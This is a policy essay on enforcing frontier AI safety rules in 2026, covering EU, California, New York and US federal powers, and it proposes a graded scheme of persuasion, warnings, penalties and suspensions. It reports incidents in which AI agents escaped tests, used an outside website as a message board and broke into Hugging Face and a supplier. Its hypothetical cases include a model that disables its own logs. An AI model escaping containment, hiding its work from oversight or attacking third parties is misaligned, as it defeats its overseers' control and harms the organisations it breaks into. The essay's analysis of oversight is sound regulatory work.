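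OpenAI had sent the Commission a report on another incident, in which its agents used an outside website as a message board. Regnier would not say when the report arrived. The date matters because providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and Cornelißen cites a report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. Unless the Commission reveals the date, other developers cannot learn how long a delay it will accept.

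In October, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests about the breaches. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

The move from voluntary documents to formal requests matters legally because the AI Office can evaluate a model for compliance only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, and documents that a company volunteers probably do not count as Article 91 information. If the formal replies are also insufficient, officials can demand access to the models. The companies also risk a fine if their replies are misleading.

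The AI Office could also evaluate a model without waiting for any reply if the Scientific Panel issued a formal alert about a systemic risk. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. A spokesperson was more cautious, saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Opening proceedings would not mean that either company had broken the law.

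### Whether the law covers tests

OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the AI Act does not apply to the lab incidents, because Article 2 excludes research, testing or development of a model before the provider places it on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the cases raise the question of whether the law covers models that escape from tests.

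One answer to this argument is that the exemption applies only before a model goes on the market. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that one of the two OpenAI models involved was the company's flagship. If customers in the EU could already use it, OpenAI would find it harder to rely on the exemption.

The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that a test stops being a simulation once an agent attacks a real company. But the companies could reply that they intended only a controlled test, and that the agents escaped from it.

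The Commission's most promising argument seems to be about risk assessment. A provider with a model on the market must assess and reduce that model's systemic risks, and a similar model's escape during a test is evidence about those risks. Officials could ask whether the company had considered the danger and protected against it, without claiming authority over the test itself. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

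Legal scholars disagree about how far the Act reaches. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that it may cover even models that a company never releases to the public. Herbosch (2026), a member of the Scientific Panel, concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach but that future incidents may fall outside the reporting duty.

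The answer will matter well beyond these two companies. If the exemption covers everything a developer does with a model before its release, the Commission could do little about the period when the company knows least about what the model can do. Reading the law very broadly would also have drawbacks, because a developer might run fewer risky tests if each one could lead to a fine. Holding companies responsible for containing their tests, rather than for any dangerous abilities the tests reveal, would avoid most of this problem.

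### Who does the work in Brussels

Stan reports that the AI Office's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff in late July. The unit has to understand the most advanced models of several companies, each of which can assign far more engineers to a dispute. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

The Commission can draw on outside help. The members of the Scientific Panel have relevant expertise, but most work in universities and have other jobs. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints from the public and from businesses that build on general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.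 Complaints could reveal violations that 36 people would not find, though someone still has to investigate each one.

### State penalties and California's suit

California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, while New York's will be able to seek up to $3 million for repeated violations of the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

No company appears to have been penalised under SB 53 by early December 2026. In February, however, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own safety framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. If that defence works, a company can benefit from unclear wording in its own framework.

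On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI*.

SB 53 alone would give the state a weak claim against OpenAI. The state would have to show that OpenAI departed from its own published plan or made a misleading statement. Under the law, loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt or killed, so the part of the law that seems most relevant to a break-in by hundreds of AI agents might not cover it.

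Other California laws could give the state more power. For example, under the state's general unfair competition law, a judge can order a company to stop a practice, whereas SB 53's penalty clause allows only fines. A trial could also make internal documents public, and outsiders would learn much more from these than from the anonymised incident summaries due in 2027. But a court case may take years, and OpenAI will probably have replaced the models involved long before it ends.

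### A stop order under export law

The US government acted much faster. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order came from the Commerce Department. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer.

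Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter cited national security but gave no details. The company believed officials were worried about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the method revealed only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. This is the company's account, and the government may have had other evidence.

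Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 30 June that the department had lifted the controls. Anthropic began restoring access the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

The episode is good evidence that a government can stop a commercial AI model almost at once, as long as the developer runs the model on computers it controls. It is much weaker evidence that stopping a model makes it safer, because the public does not know what danger the government had found or what changed before the models returned.

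For the same reason, the order could have little useful effect on other developers, who learned that the government was willing to stop a model but not how to avoid a similar order. The order also affected far more people than its wording suggested, because the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones.

### Proposals in Congress

Several federal proposals would give officials powers designed for AI safety, but none had become law by early December. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for model evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. They would not override stronger state laws.

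Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards, so a developer whose model the government blocked might have had no clear rule to follow beforehand. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Delay would then favour safety, because a developer that answered questions slowly would hold up its own release. But an understaffed regulator would also delay safe models.

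The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A company attacked by an AI agent could sue the developer directly, even if the regulator had no time to pursue the case. The draft would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, although most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months.

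Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September. The bill would impose daily penalties of up to $250,000 per violation. Mills reports that it would also create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. The Senate had not scheduled a committee vote on the bill by early October.

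A House discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would override state laws on AI development for three years. A developer that expects it to pass has less reason to fear penalties in California or New York, even if Congress never passes it.

### Which rungs are missing

The table shows the powers available at each level of an enforcement pyramid and what officials had done with them by early December 2026. The rows for persuasion and warning include informal practice, because regulators need no special power to write to a company.

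| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Persuasion** | Dialogue with providers; used since 2025 | Informal only | New office can talk to developers; not yet in force | Informal only |
| **Warning** | Formal request for information; used since August 2026 | No formal step | No formal step | No formal step |
| **Penalty** | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; not used | Up to $1 million per violation; no known penalty | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None under a frontier safety law |
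| **Stop order** | Restriction, withdrawal or recall; mentioned publicly, not used | None | Ban on operating without a current disclosure statement | Export controls; used in June 2026 |

The EU has some enforcement power at every level, but its strongest powers concern the market. The Commission can stop a company from offering a model in the EU, but Article 93 of the AI Act contains no express power to halt training or internal use, such as a company's own use of a model that disables its logs. The Commission could perhaps demand safeguards as a condition of offering the company's other models in the EU, but it is uncertain whether the law allows this.

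In California, SB 53 gives officials few options between an informal conversation and a lawsuit that would probably end in a small fine. New York sets a higher penalty for later violations, which gives its Attorney General a modest way to escalate. The state's power over unregistered companies only helps it get them to file a form and pay their fees.

The federal government can stop a model, but it has no smaller penalty for a developer that runs a poor test. American officials can make requests, seek small fines and issue very severe orders, but different people hold these powers under laws with different purposes. California therefore cannot tell a developer that ignoring a state warning will lead the Commerce Department to act.

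Few other governments could fill these gaps. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examined the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China. Of these, only the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. Almost every public evaluation body in the sample lacked the power to act on its findings.

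### Speed, cooperation and credibility

The AI Office sent its first formal questions about three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the law, which is quick for a new regulator. It has moved more slowly since then, and was still assessing replies more than four months after the Hugging Face breach. That pace may be reasonable for preparing a case that will survive in court, but it is too slow to contain a dangerous model. The June order shows that a government can act within a day when it skips the hearing and the explanation. A short suspension with stated conditions would fall between the two.

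The EU's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, a similar law covering online platforms, gives some idea of what to expect next. According to Christoph, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X within months of gaining powers under the Act. None of its early cases led to a fine in the first year, although Christoph thinks they made platforms take the law more seriously. The team handling those cases had more staff than the AI Office and years of experience in competition law, so the AI Office may need longer.

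Companies' cooperation has been mixed. Both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their breaches and gave officials documents before they had to, but the AI Office reportedly found those documents inadequate. Compliance was also incomplete with the much simpler duty to publish summaries of training content, even after it had applied for a year. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by AIAL, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, counted 39 published summaries in early August and 20 models that still appeared to lack one.

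The group also noted that many more providers had published summaries by the time enforcement began. The timing suggests that the prospect of enforcement helped, which fits the evidence on reminders and threats. But some companies may simply have left the work until the deadline. Euractiv also reports that many of the summaries contained little information.

The Commission's threats are harder to judge because it has not carried any out. A developer could see the formal requests in October as evidence that officials will escalate when voluntary cooperation falls short. It could also notice that the Commission has a small evaluation unit, disputed authority over tests and no record of fines. Officials have not named the companies that received the August requests, which adds to the uncertainty because other developers cannot tell what conduct attracted attention.

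The EU has been enforcing its rules for four months and California's law has been in effect for eleven, but no penalties are known under either, so there is no way to tell from this record whether penalties deter frontier developers. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the formal questions made any model safer. The breaches embarrassed OpenAI and Anthropic and exposed them to lawsuits, so both had reasons to improve their test environments even without a regulator.

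A year with fewer reported breaches would not be conclusive either. Suppose developers report an average of three such breaches a year and their conduct does not change. If the breaches occur independently, chance alone would produce a year with one or none about 20 per cent of the time. Fewer reports could also mean that companies had become less willing to admit to incidents after seeing what happened to those that did. Officials could begin to tell these explanations apart by comparing the reports with developers' own test logs. EU officials can demand those logs, but SB 53 gives officials no equivalent power.

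## A mix of persuasion, warnings, penalties and suspension for frontier developers

No regulator has tried a full enforcement pyramid on AI developers, so the scheme below is a proposal based on results in other industries and what is known about frontier developers. Its deadlines and amounts are guesses that a regulator would have to adjust. It assumes a single regulator that can ask questions, impose fines, and halt training, internal use or release. The European Commission has most of these powers, but the American states have few.

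### Two questions that set the first response

Officials first ask how bad the possible harm is and whether it is reversible, which determines whether the company must stop what it is doing. They then ask whether the company broke the rule because it was unable to comply, disagreed with the rule, or calculated that breaking it would be profitable. The reason determines whether it must pay a penalty.

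| Possible harm | Lack of ability | Honest disagreement | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, or easy to undo | Persuasion, with advice | Persuasion, with discussion of the rule | Penalty |
| Serious, but the company can undo it | Warning | Warning | Penalty |
| Severe and perhaps irreversible | Short suspension, no fine | Short suspension, no fine | Short suspension and penalty |

Officials will often not know at first how severe the harm could be or what caused the breach. They should prepare for the worst harm that the known facts make plausible, but assume an honest cause until they see signs of concealment. They can add a fine later if they misjudge the cause, but they may not be able to undo the harm if they wrongly let a dangerous model run.

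Britain's data protection regulator already works in a similar way. Under its policy, which Reed and colleagues quote, it generally escalates as problems become more frequent or severe, but can use its strongest powers immediately if the public needs protection. It also considers whether a firm reported itself.

### The steps and their deadlines

| Step | What triggers it | Who decides | Deadline | How the company can reply | What moves the case up | What moves it down |
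|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | A small or unclear failure | The official who supervises the company | 5 days to answer | Explain the failure, or suggest another way to meet the rule | Silence, or an answer that reveals a danger | The company fixes the fault |
| Warning | An unfixed fault, or a serious one with an honest cause | The head of supervision | 10 days to fix the fault | Correct the facts, or propose a different repair | A missed deadline | Officials confirm the repair |
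| Penalty | An ignored warning, a deliberate violation, or a third similar fault in a year | Three officials who took no part in the investigation | 20 days to reply, then 10 for the decision | See the evidence and answer it at a hearing | The violation continues | Payment, repair and a year without a similar violation |
| Short suspension | A possible harm that nobody could undo | A named senior official, then a court | Immediate; ends after 72 hours unless officials ask a court to extend it | Go to a second senior official within 24 hours, then to the court | A failed test, refused access or a broken condition | The company meets the condition in the order |
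| Long suspension or loss of licence | Repeated suspensions for the same kind of danger | A court, at the regulator's request | The court reviews the order every three months | Present evidence at a full hearing | Nothing, as this is the last step | Independent evaluators confirm that the company has corrected the cause |

A case can go from the first phone call to a fine in 45 days. If a developer releases a major model every three months, officials can finish the case before the next release. Six weeks is a long time in this industry. Dario Amodei has said that "a six-week delay is very substantial" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

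A fine of hundreds of millions of dollars would need a longer hearing. The delay does little harm as long as the company repairs the fault in the meantime and pays the fine into a court account, with the money returned with interest if it wins. But if a dispute about a dangerous-capability test is still open when the company wants to release a more capable model, the release should wait. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposes a similar rule in its August 2026 blueprint for federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. A developer that disagrees with the government about whether a safeguard is adequate would halt further development or deployment until they settle the question.

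The 72-hour limit also comes from ARI. Under its plan, only senior officials in offices named by law could issue an emergency order. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did ask, the order would still lapse if the court failed to rule within a fixed period.

These limits are one answer to the objection that officials would use their discretion arbitrarily. According to ARI, the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models without specifying its criteria, so the danger is real. A regulator could also publish the two questions it asks and give written reasons for each decision, including lenient ones.

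Persuasion can use a company's wish to attract good staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join. Almost every time, he says, those companies then became much more interested in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, but it fits the evidence that publicity works best where employees have power. If a regulator published how quickly each developer fixed its faults, recruits could compare developers.

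### Staff, and who pays for them

Six supervisors for each of eight developers would make 48 people, not counting anyone who tests models. That is already more than the 36 in the AI Office's evaluation unit. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, also point to the US government's lack of technical expertise. ARI suggests using a national laboratory's special hiring and pay rules. The two starting questions would also save some work, because one official can deal with most late documents, leaving the engineers free for cases where the harm might be irreversible.

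A levy on developers could pay for the staff, but a flat one would favour the largest companies. If compliance cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be 0.2 per cent of a $10 billion training budget and 20 per cent of a $100 million one. ARI would cover only companies that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on a company's spending rather than the size of any one model, because a fixed computing threshold covers more small companies as computing gets cheaper.

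Neither approach helps a company that has just crossed the threshold. The levy should therefore rise with spending, and the regulator should use it to pay for the outside tests the law requires.

### Credit for reporting, and heavier penalties for hiding

Officials will learn of many faults only if the company tells them. The scheme therefore has four rules on reporting:

- A company that reports an honest fault within 72 hours of having enough facts, and then repairs it, pays no fine.
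- A company that reports late, but before officials hear of the fault from someone else, pays half the normal fine.
- A company that hides a fault pays three times the normal fine, up to the legal maximum.
- A company that deliberately broke a rule and then reports itself pays no fine but gives up whatever it gained.

The half fine still gives a company that missed the deadline a reason to come forward. Without the last rule, a developer could skip a test, release its model early, confess and keep the profit.

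In the earlier example, skipping tests earned a developer $420 million, and the EU's maximum fine was $1.5 billion. Under the last rule, the company loses the $420 million if it confesses. If it hides the violation and officials discover it, it loses that gain plus the fine, or $1.92 billion. A company that cares only about money will confess only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above about 22 per cent, so credit for reporting works only alongside good detection.

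A company can also avoid having anything to report by not looking for problems. Reed and colleagues point out that a firm with little monitoring can plausibly claim ignorance, while careful monitoring produces evidence that a regulator can use against it. To remove this advantage, a regulator should treat missing records as concealment if the law required the company to keep them.

ARI would similarly penalise developers for knowingly false statements and missing records in their reports on automated AI research, and protect those that correct their own errors in good faith. No developer would face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone.

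The EU could do much of this now, because its maximum fine for misleading answers is the same as for other violations. The Commission could fine a company lightly for a fault and heavily for lying about it. In California, the maximum fine for either is $1 million.

### A late safety document

In the first of four invented cases, a developer releases a model without the transparency report the law requires. An official calls the same day to ask what happened and whether any required test is unfinished. The company replies that the employee who prepared these reports has left, sends the completed test results, and publishes the report three days later. The official records the delay and closes the case. A third late report within a year would lead to a fine.

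The question about unfinished tests matters most. If the company had admitted that its biological-weapons test was still running, the official would have stopped treating the case as late paperwork and asked a senior colleague to suspend the release that afternoon.

A regulator that could only persuade would probably handle a company's first late report as well as one that could also impose penalties, but it could do nothing more if the fifth report was late too. A regulator that could only issue fines would get its documents on time, but the company's lawyers would have good reason to say as little as possible about why one was late. A regulator that could only revoke licences could not credibly threaten to close a company over a missing web page, so the company could ignore the threat.

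### A risk report that leaves out a known finding

The second case again involves the model that switches off its logs. A manager deletes the engineers' finding from the summary of internal risks that the company sends to the regulator, and one of the engineers tells an official.

The official gives the company two days to hand over every draft of the summary. The possible harm is severe, because the model may be adding flaws to important software while nobody can review its work. The deletion also looks calculated. The regulator therefore suspends the model's internal use until the company has moved the logs to a system the model cannot reach. Staff can go back to an older model in the meantime. The regulator also begins a penalty case, in which the company faces a fine three times the one for failing to protect its logs.

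If the manager shows that the engineers had traced the missing logs to an ordinary software bug and withdrawn their finding, officials should lift the suspension and drop the penalty. They could still ask the company to list withdrawn findings in future and explain why each was withdrawn.

If a regulator could only use persuasion, the company would correct its summary, but it would learn that the only consequence of leaving something out is having to write a second draft. Dutch financial firms learned a similar lesson from friendly letters and sent in worse reports. If the regulator could only issue fines, it might win its case months later, but the model would keep disabling its logs until then. If it could only revoke the company's licence, officials would probably want much stronger evidence than one deleted paragraph, and the model would keep running while they looked for it.

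### An incident the company hides

During a test, a developer's AI agents escape onto the internet and break into a supplier's computers. The developer shuts them down, repairs the test environment and tells nobody. Five weeks later the supplier finds traces of the break-in and informs the regulator.

Suppose the normal fine for poor containment is $50 million, and the developer expects bad publicity to cost it another $60 million in lost contracts. Whether the developer reports the incident depends on how the regulator would treat it if it reported and if it didn't. In the table, *p* is the chance that the incident becomes public even if the developer doesn't report it.

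| Regulator | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | When reporting is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion only | $60 million | *p* × $60 million | Never |
| The same fine whether or not the company reports | $110 million | *p* × $110 million | Never |
| The scheme: no fine for reporting, triple for hiding | $60 million | *p* × $210 million | When *p* is above about 29% |

The first two regulators fail because each treats a company that reports itself the same as one that officials catch, so a calculating company will always stay silent unless discovery is certain. Raising the fine would not help. Fear of losing a licence would make matters worse, because the company would have more to lose by reporting.

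Under the scheme, the developer pays $150 million. It must also pause any test that gives agents internet access until an independent evaluator has checked the repairs, because officials can no longer rely on the developer's word. If the developer says it did not know the agents had reached the supplier, and its logs support that, officials should treat the case as a lack of ability and not fine it for concealment. It would still need the independent check.

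The 29 per cent figure depends on invented amounts. If the publicity would cost $300 million, the company would report only if it thought the chance of discovery was above about 67 per cent. Regulators can't do much about bad publicity, but they can raise the chance of discovery by requiring the victims of such break-ins to report them too.

### A training run that passes a legal limit

In the last case, an imaginary law forbids training runs above 10²⁷ operations without approval. A cloud supplier's records show that a developer has used 1.2 × 10²⁷. The developer puts the figure at 0.95 × 10²⁷ because it did not count the work it had to repeat after the run crashed.

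The developer could be right. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several unsettled questions about how to measure training, including how to treat repeated work and whether to count failed experiments or the computing power used to produce artificial training data.

A senior official can order a pause in training before anyone settles whether the developer counted correctly, because the developer can save the model and continue later. A 72-hour pause would cost $15 million if idle computers cost $5 million a day. If the developer had told officials in advance how it was counting, the disagreement is honest, and the regulator should decide within days, impose no fine and publish the answer for every developer. If the developer had split the run between two suppliers so that neither would notice, the evasion was deliberate. The developer should then pay a fine and delay its next release long enough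 to lose the lead it gained.

Persuasion works badly here because the developer may finish the run while the two sides are still talking. A fine also comes too late, and a company that expects a large lead may just pay it. A licensing regulator does best, since the law sets a size limit for training runs and officials can stop a run when it reaches that limit. But if they can only revoke the whole licence, they may hesitate to do so over a disputed method of counting. Checking the size of a run also doesn't show how the company tests or uses the finished model, so this regulator would miss the faults in the other three cases.

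### Three published designs

ARI, Amodei and the policy researcher Dean Ball have each proposed a way to oversee frontier developers. Ball's proposal, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), relies more on private organisations than the other two.

| | ARI | Amodei | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the developer | Government examiners, later joined by accredited private ones | Government agencies or licensed outsiders, plus evaluators inside the company | A private body that the developer chooses |
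| Main pressure to comply | Penalties and emergency orders | Government power to block training, internal use and release | Loss of protection from some lawsuits |
| Main limit on abuse of power | Review by a court | A defined administrative process | Government can withdraw a private body's licence |

ARI comes closest to the scheme. The government would set minimum standards for safety plans and examine whether each developer met them. Depending on what it found, it could impose stricter reporting duties, which would be a useful mild sanction between a warning and a fine.

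But ARI's emergency power might not cover a skipped test. To uphold an order, a court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and if nobody has tested a model, there may be no evidence either way. ARI partly deals with this by making developers write the conditions for stopping into their safety plans. A law could go further and make a skipped test enough to justify a short suspension.

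Amodei wants the government to be able to block releases and internal training or use, but through a process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Under his other main proposals, listed in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), developers would assess a new model's risks when they begin training it or using it internally, and give evaluators roughly the same access as employees. They would also wait before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. As Stanton reports them, the principles cover what developers must do and what the government may block, but include little about measures milder than blocking.

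Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has committed to only 14. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer inadequate and supposes that AI, once it begins to improve itself, needs six more generations to reach a critical level. Waiting 14 days per generation would then add 12 weeks in total, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months.

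The longer wait would also suit a regulator better. Officials could take a case from the first call to a fine within 60 days, but in 14 days they could do little more than ask a question and send a warning. A delay can also give a developer time to fix problems. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and The Straits Times reports that Amodei said this helped the company fix more than 18,000 security issues, though the number doesn't show how serious they were.

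Ball would reward developers for accepting oversight. A government commission would license several private bodies, and a developer could choose one to certify it and audit it every year. In return, people harmed when someone else misused the developer's models could not sue the developer. The developer would lose this protection if it were reckless, grossly negligent or deceitful. It would remain liable for harm from its own use of a model, so the supplier in the third case could still sue.

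Ball argues that competing private bodies could try out new methods of oversight faster than a single government regulator. But joining would be voluntary, and developers that did not fear lawsuits would have little reason to do so. A private body also could not halt the training run in the fourth case. It could only withdraw the developer's certificate. ARI rejects the central bargain in Ball's proposal and would give developers no immunity for passing an examination. That seems safer while nobody knows how reliable the examinations are.

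### Keeping the overseers independent

A developer that chooses its own overseer will be tempted to choose a lenient one, as plants in Gujarat could when they hired their own auditors. To discourage this, Ball proposes that the government revoke the licence of any private body it finds negligent. All the developers that body had certified would then lose their protection, so careful developers would avoid lax bodies.

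With so few developers, the threat to revoke a private certifier's licence may be hard to carry out. If three private bodies certified eight companies, revoking one body's licence could remove protection from two or three companies at once, including some that had done nothing wrong. Officials might hesitate to do this, as mine inspectors hesitated to use their strongest power.

ARI relies more on limiting examiners' financial dependence on developers. Developers would pay examination fees into a fund run by the regulator, and no private examiner could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. Examiners would rotate, and the law would restrict them from taking jobs at developers they had examined. Once private examiners were ready, two would cover each area of risk at each developer, one chosen by the developer and the other assigned by the government. A large difference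 between their findings would prompt a review.

These are good protections against capture, but none would stop a government from appointing a friendly agency head. ARI would also end the system after nine years unless Congress renewed it, so legislators would have to consider whether it still works. But as the end approaches, companies would have less reason to worry about how the regulator will treat them later.

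### When enforcement fails

Even a well-run regulator will miss some violations and may be unable to reach developers in other countries. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They argue that institutions need serious reform and that resilience, the most neglected defence against AI risks, must become central. They think slowing AI can gain valuable time, but they criticise those who treat it as the main way to keep society safe.

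Their argument supports a modest view of what enforcement can do, but enforcement is still needed. Better defences and enforcement also help each other. In the earlier example of an untested model, stopping it first cost less than persuasion if the monthly risk of disaster was above about 1 in 24,000. If better defences halved the damage, that threshold would double to about 1 in 12,000, so officials could start with persuasion in more cases. For example, if hospitals could keep working through a cyberattack, a regulator would have more time to find out whether a developer had made an honest mistake.

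### Moving abroad, and complying together

A strict regulator may drive developers to other countries, but giving up a large market is expensive. If the developer with $50 billion in revenue earns a fifth of it in the EU, leaving would cost it $10 billion a year, while two month-long suspensions would cost about $840 million. The EU could still lose the ability to monitor training and internal use elsewhere, unless it made market access conditional on letting evaluators visit the sites where this work happens.

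Strict rules could also help foreign rivals that are not subject to them. Asked whether regulation would let China catch up, Amodei proposes combining it with strict export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, blocks on China's remote use of data centres, and better protection for model weights, according to Stanton. As Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei has a commercial interest in weaker Chinese competition. Ball thinks that export controls have slowed China but also pushed it to build its own chip industry, which would eventually make the controls useless. The controls may therefore allow strict rules for some years without China gaining much ground, but not permanently.

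Developers could also try to address the race themselves by agreeing that none will release a model before it has passed certain tests. But competition law generally forbids rivals to agree on when to sell their products, even with good motives. Ball warns that sharing safety information directly could also break antitrust law, and suggests that a government or private body act as an intermediary.

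The scheme does not require such an agreement, because the regulator requires the same test of all developers whose models have similar abilities and deals with each company separately. Officials then publish which companies have completed the test. In the earlier game between two developers, this information could make both careful without a higher penalty. Officials should not pass on planned release dates, though, because rivals could use them to coordinate their sales.
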